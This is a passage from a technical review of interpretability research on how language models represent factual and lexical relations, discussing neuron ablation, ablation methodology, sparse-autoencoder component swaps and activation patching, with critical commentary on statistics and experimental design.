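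The fit may also depend on the prompt and the layer. Hernandez and colleagues got nearly the same decoder accuracy for capitals, 0.84 to 0.87, with four prompt wordings. But *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different measure of linearity and found that linearity varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that these formulas reflect how models behave. Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented people, places and things. The models were more likely to make up an answer instead of responding that they did not know when a linear decoder fit the relation well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. For these relations,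 wrong answers about real subjects were also more likely to be of the right kind, such as a country when the question asked for one. This would be expected if a shared property helps a model produce the right kind of answer even when it cannot retrieve the fact. But the relations also differ in how common they are and how many answers they have, and Lu and colleagues do not treat their correlations as proof of a mechanism.

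A causal version of cross-evaluation would require changing the model's activations. Hernandez and colleagues made such edits, but measured success only on the relation that supplied the decoder. A researcher could edit the vector for Australia so that the model gives "Ottawa" as its capital, then ask for its largest city and its currency. If the largest city changed to Toronto but the currency stayed the same, the edit would have changed something that the capital and largest-city relations share. If all three answers became Canadian, the edit would probably have replaced Australia with Canada altogether.

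## Silencing the neurons of one relation and testing the others

If two relations depend on the same parts of a model, damaging the parts that one uses should also harm the other. Liu and colleagues tested this for every ordered pair of 12 factual relations in Llama 2 7B and 13B (7 and 13 billion parameters). Their study is the most direct published measurement of the effects between relations.

The facts come from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built for their linear decoders. Six of the twelve relations link a company to its chief executive and its headquarters, a landmark to its country and its continent, a product to its maker, and a star to its constellation. The other six link a person to their father, mother, occupation, musical instrument, sport and playing position. Liu and colleagues kept only relations with more than 300 facts, which excluded country to capital. They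 also left out antonyms, which are not facts about the world, so the map covers none of the three running examples.

### How to find a relation's neurons

For each relation, the team set aside 50 facts for testing and used the rest to find neurons. They turned each fact into a short question, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", with no examples in the prompt. They counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens matched those of the right answer. To find the neurons, they took the questions the model answered correctly and added four times as many questions about other relations.

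They then scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers on how well its output, averaged over the tokens of a question, separates the two groups. The score is the average precision, which works as follows:

1. Rank all the questions by the neuron's output, from highest to lowest.
2. At each question about the chosen relation, calculate what share of the questions so far are about that relation.
3. Average these shares.

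Suppose two questions are about sport and eight are about other relations. A neuron that ranks the sport questions first and second scores (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. One that ranks them first and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. With many questions in the same proportion, a neuron whose output is unrelated to sport scores about 0.2, because one question in five is about sport.

Liu and colleagues call the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons (0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7B model) relation-specific. But a neuron can score well without being specific to one relation. If the comparison questions came evenly from the other 11 relations, a neuron that responded equally to questions about fathers and mothers would score about 0.73 for fathers, because only one in 11 comparison questions would be about mothers.

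The team silenced the neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then asked the model about the 50 held-out facts. Accuracy fell clearly on most relations, though it reached zero only for a landmark's country in the 13B model. Silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference, averaged over ten draws. The held-out facts concern different people, companies and places from the facts used to find the neurons, so the neurons can't just be storing individual names. The relation neurons also lie mostly in the middle layers, whereas *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons selective for a single person or thing cluster in the early layers.

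A bigger concern is that each relation has only one or two English question templates, and the team used the same ones to find the neurons and to test them. A neuron that responds to the phrase "plays the sport of" would score very well, whether or not the model uses it to work out the sport.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied the same ranking method to sentences without fixed templates, in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. A simple classifier trained on the top features identified which of five relations a sentence expressed with 80–86% accuracy using activations from the feed-forward layers, and 90–91% using the separate outputs of the attention heads. In a harder version with 16 relations, typical vocabulary could account for only 5–8% of the classifier's errors. Relations are therefore distinguishable even when the wording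 varies, and attention heads carry at least as much of the signal as the neurons. But Popovič and Färber did not silence any of these features, so their results don't show which ones the model uses.

### The effects between relations

Silencing one relation's neurons often changed accuracy on others. These are some of the effects that Liu and colleagues single out:

| Silenced neurons | Tested relation | 7B model | 13B model |
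|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | Playing position | large drop | large drop |
| Playing position | Athlete's sport | no comparable drop | no comparable drop |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | drop | drop |
| Company's chief executive | Company's headquarters | small gain | small gain |
| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | gain | drop |

Silencing the neurons for fathers also lowered accuracy on mothers. Liu and colleagues use the term versatility for the way some neurons matter to several relations, and they find it in loosely related pairs as well as close ones. For example, they suggest that constellations and continents both involve an abstract notion of location. That is possible, but with 132 ordered pairs in each model, a few unrelated ones will show an effect by chance, and it is easy to think of a link afterwards.

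The team calls the gains interference because it thinks some neurons disrupt the model's handling of other relations. In the 7B model, accuracy on the mother relation rose when the team silenced the neurons of any one of five other relations, most of them not closely related to it. The relative measure exaggerates small gains on relations where the model's accuracy was already low.

A gain could also come from the model beginning its answer differently. Since only the first two tokens count, an answer that starts with "Her name is" is marked wrong even if the right name follows. Silencing neurons might make the model start with the name, which would raise its accuracy without making it any better at producing the right name. Comparing the full answers before and after silencing would show how often this happens.

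### Why shared neurons do not predict the damage

Two random lists of 3,000 neurons from the 7B model would have about 11 in common. The lists for father and mother share 2,053, and those for occupation and playing position share 297. But Liu and colleagues found that silencing one relation's neurons does not reliably have a large effect on another relation, even when their lists overlap heavily.

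One reason is that the ranking is correlational. A neuron gets onto the list when its output is higher on questions about the relation, even if no later part of the model uses that output for the answer. Two relations can share hundreds of such neurons, and silencing them would not harm the model's answers about either relation.

The damage can also come from neurons on only one of the lists. A sport neuron that ranks just below the cut-off for playing position does not count towards the overlap, but the model may still need it to work out the position. Even a neuron the model uses for both relations may push towards the right answer for one relation and away from it for the other.

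Silencing the father neurons also silences 68% of the neurons on the mother list, so the father and mother interventions are nearly the same experiment. Some of this overlap may exist only because the father and mother questions are largely about the same celebrities. A better test would separately silence the 2,053 shared neurons and the 947 that are only on the father list, then compare the effects on the mother questions.

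Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the overlaps by identifying neurons for types of subject, such as companies or landmarks. They used incomplete sentences such as "Lincoln has a", whose continuation depends on the subject rather than on one of the 12 relations. In the 13B model, the neurons for a company's chief executive overlapped with those for companies in general, and the neurons for a landmark's continent overlapped with those for landmarks. Most neurons were on either a relation list or a subject list, but not both. However, the neurons that two relations share may respond to the type of subject rather than to the relation.

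### From ten neurons to 50,000

The results depend on how many neurons the researchers silence. In the 7B model, they tried nine amounts from 10 to 50,000. Silencing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on musical instruments fell by a similar amount. For most relations, accuracy dropped substantially only when they silenced 3,000 or 10,000 neurons. The model still named about 20% of occupations correctly with 50,000 silenced. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

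Accuracy on the other relations stayed roughly stable until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were silenced. The 3,000 used for the main map is therefore a compromise, large enough to harm most relations but close to the point where the damage begins to spread. The map would look more modular with 500 neurons and less modular with 20,000.

The team found that silencing more of a relation's neurons breaks more of its facts, which they call cumulativity. To see whether the additional neurons alone were responsible, they took the questions that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons silenced but not with 3,000, and silenced only the additional 2,000. Across the 12 relations, the model failed 25 of these 103 questions. It failed the other 78 only when both groups were silenced, so either group was enough for the model to answer them. Playing position was an exception, as the model failed 11 of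 its 20 questions with only the 2,000 silenced.

Facts that the model still recalled after 3,000 neurons were silenced tended to be more common in Dolma, a public collection of text that the team used in place of Llama 2's undisclosed training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11). If rare facts are easier to disrupt, a relation made up of obscure facts will look as if it depends on the neurons of many other relations. In the 13B model, silencing the neurons of many other relations affected answers about mothers and occupations. This could mean that these answers are easy to disrupt rather than that they share neurons with all those relations.

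Silencing one relation's top 50,000 neurons, about 6% of the total, rarely brought accuracy on the other relations close to zero. The exception was company headquarters, where silencing the top 50,000 brought accuracy on all 12 relations close to zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that these include neurons the model needs to produce any text.

Newer models can show a similar collapse with far fewer neurons silenced. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, silenced the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven broader tasks, such as maths and translation. In Qwen3 8B, this brought accuracy on nearly every task close to zero, whichever task the neurons came from. Only 316 of the 5,529 neurons on each list were common to all seven tasks. When the team left these shared neurons active, silencing the rest of a task's list harmed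 only that task. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with the neurons common to all 12 relations left active would show how much of the damage between relations comes from shared neurons.

### Other languages and the larger model

Liu and colleagues translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and silenced the neurons they had found with English questions. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all of these languages, although it was already low for some relations in Chinese and Japanese. This is some evidence that the neurons don't respond only to English wording, since silencing a neuron that did should not affect answers to a question in French.

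The transfer was not complete. In the 13B model, silencing the neurons for a landmark's country removed the ability to name that country in English but did not fully remove it in German. The tests in each language also compared accuracy only before and after silencing the relation's own neurons. Silencing the neurons for instruments and testing constellations in German would show whether the damage is specific to the relation in that language too.

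Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the 7B and 13B models, although both learned from the same data. Silencing other relations' neurons harmed most relations less in the 13B model, though the 3,000 silenced neurons are also a smaller share of that model. The relation between landmarks and countries was an exception. Its neurons overlapped heavily with those of other relations about location, and silencing them harmed those relations much more than in the 7B model.

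Silencing the country neurons improved performance on continents in the 7B model but reduced it in the 13B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that knowing the country helps the larger model infer the continent. If so, the two models answer the same question in different ways, and an effect measured between two relations applies to the model tested, not to language models in general. The reversal could also be partly noise.

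### How much 50 facts can show

With 50 facts per relation, each fact is worth two percentage points. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 14 points either side of the estimate. Some relations have two question templates, but two wordings of the same question are not independent evidence.

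The comparison is more precise than this suggests, because the same facts appear before and after silencing, and only those whose answers change matter. If silencing had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The probability that six changes all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The table gives this probability for several invented results:

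| Facts lost | Facts gained | Change in accuracy | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −8 points | 13% |
| 6 | 2 | −8 points | 29% |
| 6 | 0 | −12 points | 3% |
| 13 | 0 | −26 points | 0.02% |

A cell needs a net change of at least six facts to pass the usual 5% threshold. That is a relative drop of 0.15 for a relation the model originally gets 80% right, and 0.30 for one it gets 40% right. Since each map has 132 cells off the diagonal, as many as six or seven could pass this threshold by chance. To keep the chance of any false positive in the whole map below 5%, a cell would need 13 losses and no gains.

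By this standard, the large drops on a relation's own facts are reliable, and so are large effects between relations that appear in both models, such as the one from sport to playing position. The small gain on company headquarters is not reliable, even though it appears in both models, because both answered the same 50 questions. Small effects that appear in only one model are the least reliable, and they may account for several of the differences between the two maps.

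### What setting a neuron to zero removes

Testing more facts would reduce sampling error, but setting the neurons to zero is a separate problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components. A neuron may be active on every question and only slightly more active on questions about one relation.

For example, suppose a neuron's output is 12 on questions about sport and 10 on all others. The information about sport is the difference of 2. Setting the neuron to zero removes that difference, but it also removes 10 from the output on every question. If later layers depend on an input of about 10, accuracy on the other relations may fall even though the neuron carries information only about sport. Setting the neuron to 10 instead would remove the sport signal and leave the other questions almost unchanged.

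Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every kind of ablation on one scale. They compare a neuron's output on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and measure how far an intervention moves the output from one towards the other:

dose = (original output − new output) / (original output − output on the matched prompt)

A dose of 0 changes nothing, and a dose of 1 gives the neuron the value it would have on the other prompt. In the example above, setting the neuron to 10 is a dose of 1, and setting it to zero is a dose of 6. Doses between 0 and 1 keep the neuron within the range that the model normally produces. With zero ablation, the dose is different for every pair of prompts, and the researcher doesn't control it. Mean ablation has the same drawback, though its doses are closer to neutral on average.

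Zero ablation can therefore make relations look more dependent on each other than they are, though it does not always do so. Han and colleagues compared mean and zero ablation on neurons for broad skills in Qwen2.5 32B. In one domain, accuracy on the targeted skill fell by 6.2 percentage points with mean ablation and 8.5 with zero ablation, while other skills lost less than one point either way. However, they silenced only the top 0.1% of neurons, selected by their estimated effect on the answer. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with each neuron set to its average activation on the other relations would show which effects depend on using zero.

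### When other components compensate

Silencing can also understate how much a relation depends on a set of neurons, because other components may make up for part of the loss, as backup heads do. Researchers call this self-repair. Liu and colleagues connect cumulativity to this kind of redundancy. It could explain why the 78 questions failed only when both groups of neurons were silenced.

Ahmad and colleagues found a simpler mechanism for self-repair than backup components switching on after damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many components in later layers, which the researchers call counterweights, already pushed the verdict in the opposite direction in the undamaged model. When the researchers weakened the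 signal from the main neurons, the counterweights' opposition weakened too, so the verdict changed less than expected.

A counterweight should change in proportion to the damage, whereas a backup would do nothing until the damage reached some level, and its contribution would then rise. The researchers fitted a straight line to each component's contribution at three levels of damage and used it to predict the contribution at untested levels. The typical error was at most 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. These proportions may not hold for the whole model, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

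Counterweights may not work the same way for relations between words, since the evidence comes from a single task with two possible answers. If they do, silencing the sport neurons could remove something the model uses for another relation and also release an opposing component, so that the two effects cancel, as they did for Wang's two groups of heads. Measuring the probability of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, would reveal some weaker effects, but not those that cancel exactly.

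### Neurons that help one task and hinder another

Interference requires neurons that make the right answer less likely on some tasks. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons by estimating how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They call neurons that raise it "good" for the task and those that lower it "bad". To improve performance on a task, they doubled the output of its good neurons and set that of its bad ones to zero.

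They tested whether improving one task harms another in Llama 2 7B, using sentiment classification and common-sense questions. The figures are changes relative to the original accuracy, which was 56% on both tasks:

| Adjusted neurons | Sentiment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| For sentiment | +10.7% | −11.8% |
| For common sense | −18.3% | +10.7% |

Each adjustment helped its own task and hurt the other. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 56% to about 46% when the team boosted the common-sense neurons. This supports the idea that tasks interfere, since a model's settings for one task can be wrong for another. But the team adjusted 1,200 neurons for sentiment and 500 for common sense, so the result applies to each group as a whole, not necessarily to every neuron in it. Doubling a neuron's output can also take it outside its normal range, as setting it to zero can.

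Other neurons either helped on all four tasks in the study or hurt on all four. When the team silenced helpful ones and doubled the activations of harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total, accuracy fell by an average of 38.5% in Llama 2 7B and 14.5% in Llama 2 13B. Liu and colleagues also found a smaller effect in the larger model for most relations.

These tasks are broader than a relation between two words, and no one has sorted the neurons for Liu and colleagues' 12 relations by whether they help or hurt the right answer. The closest evidence for word relations comes from attention heads. Wang found a group of heads that worked against the right answer on number rules but supported it on antonyms. Ranking neurons by how much each one helps or hurts the right answer would test whether the gains in Liu and colleagues' map come from silencing neurons that hurt performance on the tested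 relation.

### Damaging one relation's representation

An earlier approach tried to damage a model's representation of one relation while disturbing everything else as little as possible. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that fill in a missing word. The paper used 14 relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, including "is a", "part of", "made of", "used for" and "at location", but not antonyms, translation or capitals. A typical question is "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", with the answer "device".

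The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a small separate network, to tell from the model's final-layer vectors whether a word stands in the chosen relation to the blank.
2. Change the vector at the blank in the direction that makes the probe report that the relation is absent, moving each number in the vector by at most 0.1.
3. Let the model fill in the blank from the altered vector, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

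The researchers reasoned that a competent model should change its answer to a "part of" question when they damage "part of", and keep it when they damage any of the other 13 relations. The competence score for a task averages over all 14 interventions:

competence = [(1 − overlap after damaging the task's own relation) + sum of the overlaps after damaging each of the other 13] / 14

Overlap is the share of the model's top predictions that stay the same. BERT scored 0.381 on average and RoBERTa 0.334, although both were about 31% accurate. Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.071, the score of a model whose predictions change completely after every intervention. They conclude that both models distinguish the relevant relation from the others.

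That conclusion does not follow from the scores. Suppose 36% of a model's predictions stay the same whichever relation the researchers damage. This model makes no distinction between relations, yet it scores (0.64 + 13 × 0.36) / 14 = 0.38, the same as BERT. A model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, because 13 of the 14 terms are higher when predictions stay the same.

Under the formula, BERT's score of 0.381 also means that the average overlap after damaging an unrelated relation was between 0.33 and 0.41, so about 60% or more of its top predictions changed when they should have stayed the same. Either the model uses many relations for every task, or the method damages much more than its target. Davies and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. They cite later work which found that the more thoroughly methods of this kind, including theirs, change the target,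 the more they disturb other properties. They also treat the 14 relations as independent, though knowing what something is made of often helps to identify what it is.

A different summary of the results could still settle the question. The overlaps for every combination of damaged relation and tested task form a 14-by-14 cross-task effect matrix. Comparing the diagonal with the other cells in each column would show, for example, whether damaging the "part of" neurons harms "part of" questions more than damaging the "made of" neurons does.

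## Separating the relation from the word it is applied to

The neuron lists that Liu and colleagues compiled for a relation included some that respond to the type of subject, such as companies or landmarks. Silencing the listed neurons can therefore disturb the subject as well as the relation. A more selective experiment changes only one of them. If a model represents "capital of" separately from "China", a researcher should be able to replace "China" with "Nigeria" inside the model and get "Abuja", or keep "China", replace "capital of" with "language of", and get "Chinese".

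### Grouping features into components

Single neurons are awkward units for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of fixed directions, called features, with only a few active at once:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. Setting aᵢ to zero removes the feature, and raising it amplifies the feature. Training autoencoders for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published sets, such as *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for Google's Gemma 2 models.

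Researchers disagree about how much these features reveal. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which autoencoders with parts frozen at random values did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, groups features that fire together into components, then swaps the components. The team used Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, and three sets of tasks:

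- 10 countries, each with its capital, currency and language
- 11 English words, each translated into Spanish, French and German
- 8 English verbs, each with a synonym, an antonym, its past tense, its capitalised form and its first letter

For the capital of China, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Give the model three solved examples, about Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then an unfinished sentence about China.
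2. In each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active at some token.
3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt has a correlation above 0.9.
4. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. Each linked group that remains is a component.
5. Set each component to zero in turn and measure how far the model's predictions shift.

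Usually only two or three components had a large effect, and the team chose among them by hand. For countries, they picked components whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way. They then kept the features that recurred for China across all three facts, and for "capital" across all ten countries. So they selected the components partly because they showed the behaviour the team wanted to explain. The correlations are not strong evidence either. "China" occurs only once in the prompt, so any two features that fire only on that word correlate perfectly, whatever they represent.

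The swaps are a better test, because the team ran them on newly worded questions without examples. These are the model's most likely next words when the question is about the capital of China. The first three rows come from the original prompt with examples:

| Removed | Amplified | Most likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | Beijing 97% |
| China | – | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 10% |
| capital | – | "the" 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6% |
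| China | Nigeria | Abuja 87% |
| capital | language | Mandarin 35%, Chinese 28%, English 20% |
| China and capital | Nigeria and language | English 75%, Yoruba 4%, Igbo 4% |

Without the China component, the model still named capitals, but of other countries. When the team amplified the Nigeria component in its place, the model gave Nigeria's capital, although the question was still about China. The last row is less clear than it looks, because "English" already had a probability of 20% when the team changed only the relation. Yoruba and Igbo are better signs that the model was answering about Nigeria.

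### How often the swaps worked

A swap counted as successful if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified component:

| What the team swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China → Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital → language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For countries and translation, the model evidently keeps the relation and the concept separate enough that either can be changed on its own. The country results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Twelve of the 270 country swaps in the first row succeeded only because the expected answer stayed the same, since France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the expected language for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States is English.

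Tuning probably inflates the figures more. The team raised each amplified feature by a fraction of its highest recorded activation, and reported results for the fraction that worked best on these same tests. Swapping countries succeeded 96% of the time at a fraction of 0.10, but only 54% at 0.20.

Whole components worked better than single features, though one feature produced most of the effect. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country and fact, the three success rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%. The components also don't capture everything about a concept. After the team removed "fish" and amplified "here", the model gave the Spanish and German words for "sea", so some trace of "fish" must have remained.

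They also removed components without amplifying anything and tested all three sets of tasks. The model had answered every question correctly before, so the relative drops are easy to calculate:

| Removed components | Test: country facts | Test: translation | Test: verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Verbs | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

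The diagonal leaves out questions about the concept and relation whose components the team removed, so it shows the damage to other questions in the same set. The components for countries and translation are fairly specific. Removing the verb components harms all three sets almost equally. This could be a one-way effect from verbs to country facts, but the damage would also be even if these components were important for producing text in general. Removing random groups of features of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations. The table also combines antonyms with first letters and past tenses, so it doesn't show what happens to capitals when only the antonym components are removed.

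### Why antonyms resisted the method

The average for verbs combines very different results for different relations. Amplifying the first-letter component made the model give the first letter 81% of the time, and amplifying the capitalisation component made it capitalise the word 31% of the time. The components for synonym, antonym and past tense never worked, in 32 attempts each.

Yet the team could often swap the verb itself. When the question asked for an antonym and they replaced one verb with another, the model gave an antonym of the new verb 45% of the time. For synonyms, the figure was 61%. Because the relation survived the change, the model must represent "antonym" at least partly separately from the verb. But the team failed to find a group of features that could impose the relation on a question about something else.

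Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to antonyms having no distinct class of answers. The capital component works by promoting names of cities, and the French component by promoting French words. But almost any word can be the opposite of another, and the right one depends on the sense and part of speech. They suggest that attention heads carry relations like antonymy, since function vectors work well for antonyms and past tenses.

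The idea that working components promote a class of answers fits several other results. The first-letter task, which worked best of the verb tasks, has only 26 possible answers. The capitalisation component seems to promote a style of writing rather than an operation on the given word. When the team amplified it during questions about the past tense, the model wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word". Todd and colleagues found a similar contrast when they rebuilt function vectors from their top decoded words. The rebuilt vectors largely worked for capitals but not for antonyms. Past tenses fit the idea less well, because they form a recognisable class.

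The suggestion about attention heads explains less. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, which these autoencoders take as input, so a relation that heads carry could still appear among the features. The selection steps may have removed it, since a feature for opposites might be active on more than 1% of text or rank below the top five at every token.

For verbs, the team also used a separate component for each combination of verb and relation, because this worked best. Such a component might represent "break in an antonym question" rather than the verb or the relation alone. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests features against such combinations, for example the word "actor" in the role of subject.

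### Antonym features in another model

A different search did find features for antonyms. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an older model of similar size. They started from a task vector, averaged over the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold". Passing this vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, partly because an average over many prompts does not resemble the single activations the autoencoder learned from. The team therefore adjusted the weights of the features to minimise this quantity:

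loss = prediction error on prompts without examples + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The second term pushes the weights of unnecessary features to zero. Across several Gemma models and autoencoders, this removed 50–80% of the active features and preserved the vector's effect on the prediction error.

One of the remaining features fires on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. When the team added single features to prompts without examples, most improved only one task. The translation tasks, however, shared a general translation feature and needed another for the language. This matches the separation between meaning and target language that Lasnier and colleagues found in attention heads.

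So the failure with antonyms in Gemma 2 2B is probably due more to the method than to the model. The comparison isn't exact, because Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much a feature reduced the prediction error, which is an easier test than changing the answer. Their results also suggest that heads and features describe the same process. Other features, which worked best one layer earlier, fire on the answers in the examples, such as "cold". Removing them weakened the features at the arrows, and attention carries information from the answers to the arrows.

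For each task, they then removed the most important features until its score fell to 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's score and 0 is the score with all the candidate features removed. Scores on most other tasks fell only slightly. The main exceptions were pairs of translation tasks, and the two tasks that name the language of a person or a place. This looks like the separate pattern, but the search covered only the last eight of the model's 18 layers. The team left out the earlier layers because they mostly process individual tokens, but different tasks seem most likely to share machinery in those layers.

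### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues studied why some features are harder to steer with than others. They removed each feature on many prompts in Gemma 2 2B and recorded which words became more or less likely each time. Removing features connected with a city's country often changed the output in an organised way, usually along several directions rather than one. Removing features involved in operations, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule, mostly had scattered effects.

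This is expected if an operation's output depends on its input. Copying, for example, makes "chair" more likely in one prompt and "river" more likely in another. The study did not include antonyms, but the output of "opposite of" also depends on the input word, so removing or amplifying an "opposite of" feature might not affect particular words consistently, even if the feature matters.

The features for facts and operations did not overlap, but this is weak evidence of separate machinery because the team selected them in different ways, using interventions for the facts and frequent activity for the operations. The translation results are more informative. With one type of autoencoder, the team found 16 features that were active on nearly all translation prompts. Eight of these were also on the list for an unrelated task, in which the model learns arbitrary labels for groups of words. Removing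 all 16 reduced translation accuracy from 100% to 66%, while removing comparable random features left it at 97.5%. Part of what looks like a translation mechanism may therefore be a more general mechanism for following the pattern in a prompt.

### Recognising a relation between two given words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) gave the model both words of each pair. They tested antonyms, synonyms and two directions of a hierarchy, from "dog" up to "animal" (hypernym) and from "dog" down to "beagle" (hyponym). They put 1,000 pairs for each relation, and 1,000 unrelated pairs, into neutral sentences and trained a probe to identify the relation from the model's activations.

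Antonyms were the easiest relation to recognise in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best accuracy was 98% on antonyms and 74% on synonyms. The researchers then took the few hundred autoencoder features that mattered most to a probe. They added these features to unrelated pairs to see how often the verdict switched to the chosen relation, and removed them from related pairs to see how often the correct verdict was lost:

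| Relation | Added: Pythia-70M | Added: GPT-2 | Added: Llama 3.1 8B | Removed: Pythia-70M | Removed: GPT-2 | Removed: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Hypernym | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Hyponym | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The effects are large in Llama and small in the other two models. This could mean that larger models represent relations more compactly, but the three models also differ in their training data and autoencoders. GPT-2 has more parameters than Pythia-70M but mostly shows weaker effects, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

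A bigger limitation is that these figures describe the probe's output, not what the model would write. They show that a small set of features in Llama contains most of the evidence that two words are opposites, but the model might use something else to produce "cold" when given only "hot". The results therefore don't conflict with the failed antonym swaps in Gemma 2 2B, where the model had to produce the antonym itself.

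### When the relation and the word arrive

In Gemma 2 2B, concepts appear in earlier layers than relations. Deng and colleagues found that eight of the ten country components, and all the word and verb components, began in the first layer. Most relation components for country facts and translation occupied only the last quarter to half of the network. The relation components for verbs were more spread out, but also denser in the later layers.

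An earlier experiment seems to give the opposite order. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) gave Mistral 7B prompts and added noise to the subject, such as "banana" in a question about its colour. They then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They repeated this with noise added to the words for the relation instead. At the final position of the prompt, restoring a vector in the first few of the model's 32 layers had no effect in either case. From about layer 4 to layer 15 it helped only when the noise was on the relation, and from layer 16 onwards it helped in both cases.

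The two findings are compatible because they concern different positions in the prompt. A feature for China can fire on the word "China" in the first layer, long before information about China reaches the end of the prompt.

If the middle layers at the final position contain only the relation, it should be possible to move it to another question. Wang, Whyte and Xu took the vectors at the final position of a question about the colour of milk and copied them into a question about the taste of blueberries. The answer "blue" would mean that only the relation had moved, and "white" would mean that milk had come with it. They copied all layers up to a chosen point and repeated the test for ten factual relations:

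| Last layer copied | Answer for the original subject ("blue") | Answer for the imported subject ("white") |
|---|---|---|
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

For capitals, the figures were 88% and 4% in the first row, and 3% and 94% in the second. The layer therefore determines whether a transplant moves only the relation or the whole question. A researcher who copied activations from a late layer could wrongly conclude that the relation and subject are inseparable.

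How much earlier the relation takes effect than the subject depends partly on the wording. Most of the tests named the subject first and the relation nearer the end. When the researchers reversed the order, the relation still took effect first, but the gap was much smaller.

For linguistic relations such as past tenses and comparatives, by contrast, the input word had a strong effect at the final position from the first layer, while the effect of the relation rose gradually. There may therefore be no layer where the relation is present without the word. Wang, Whyte and Xu suggest that the word has an early effect because grammatical rules require less processing of its meaning than facts do. The input word was also closer to the end of the prompt in these tasks, which could be another reason its effect appeared early.

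The component method also failed on past tenses, but that doesn't prove the tense can't be separated from the verb. Hendel and colleagues' vector for "-ing" forms worked on new verbs even in past-tense prompts, perhaps because they had extracted it with a dummy query, which kept the real verb out of the vector.

### Names and roles in a stated relationship

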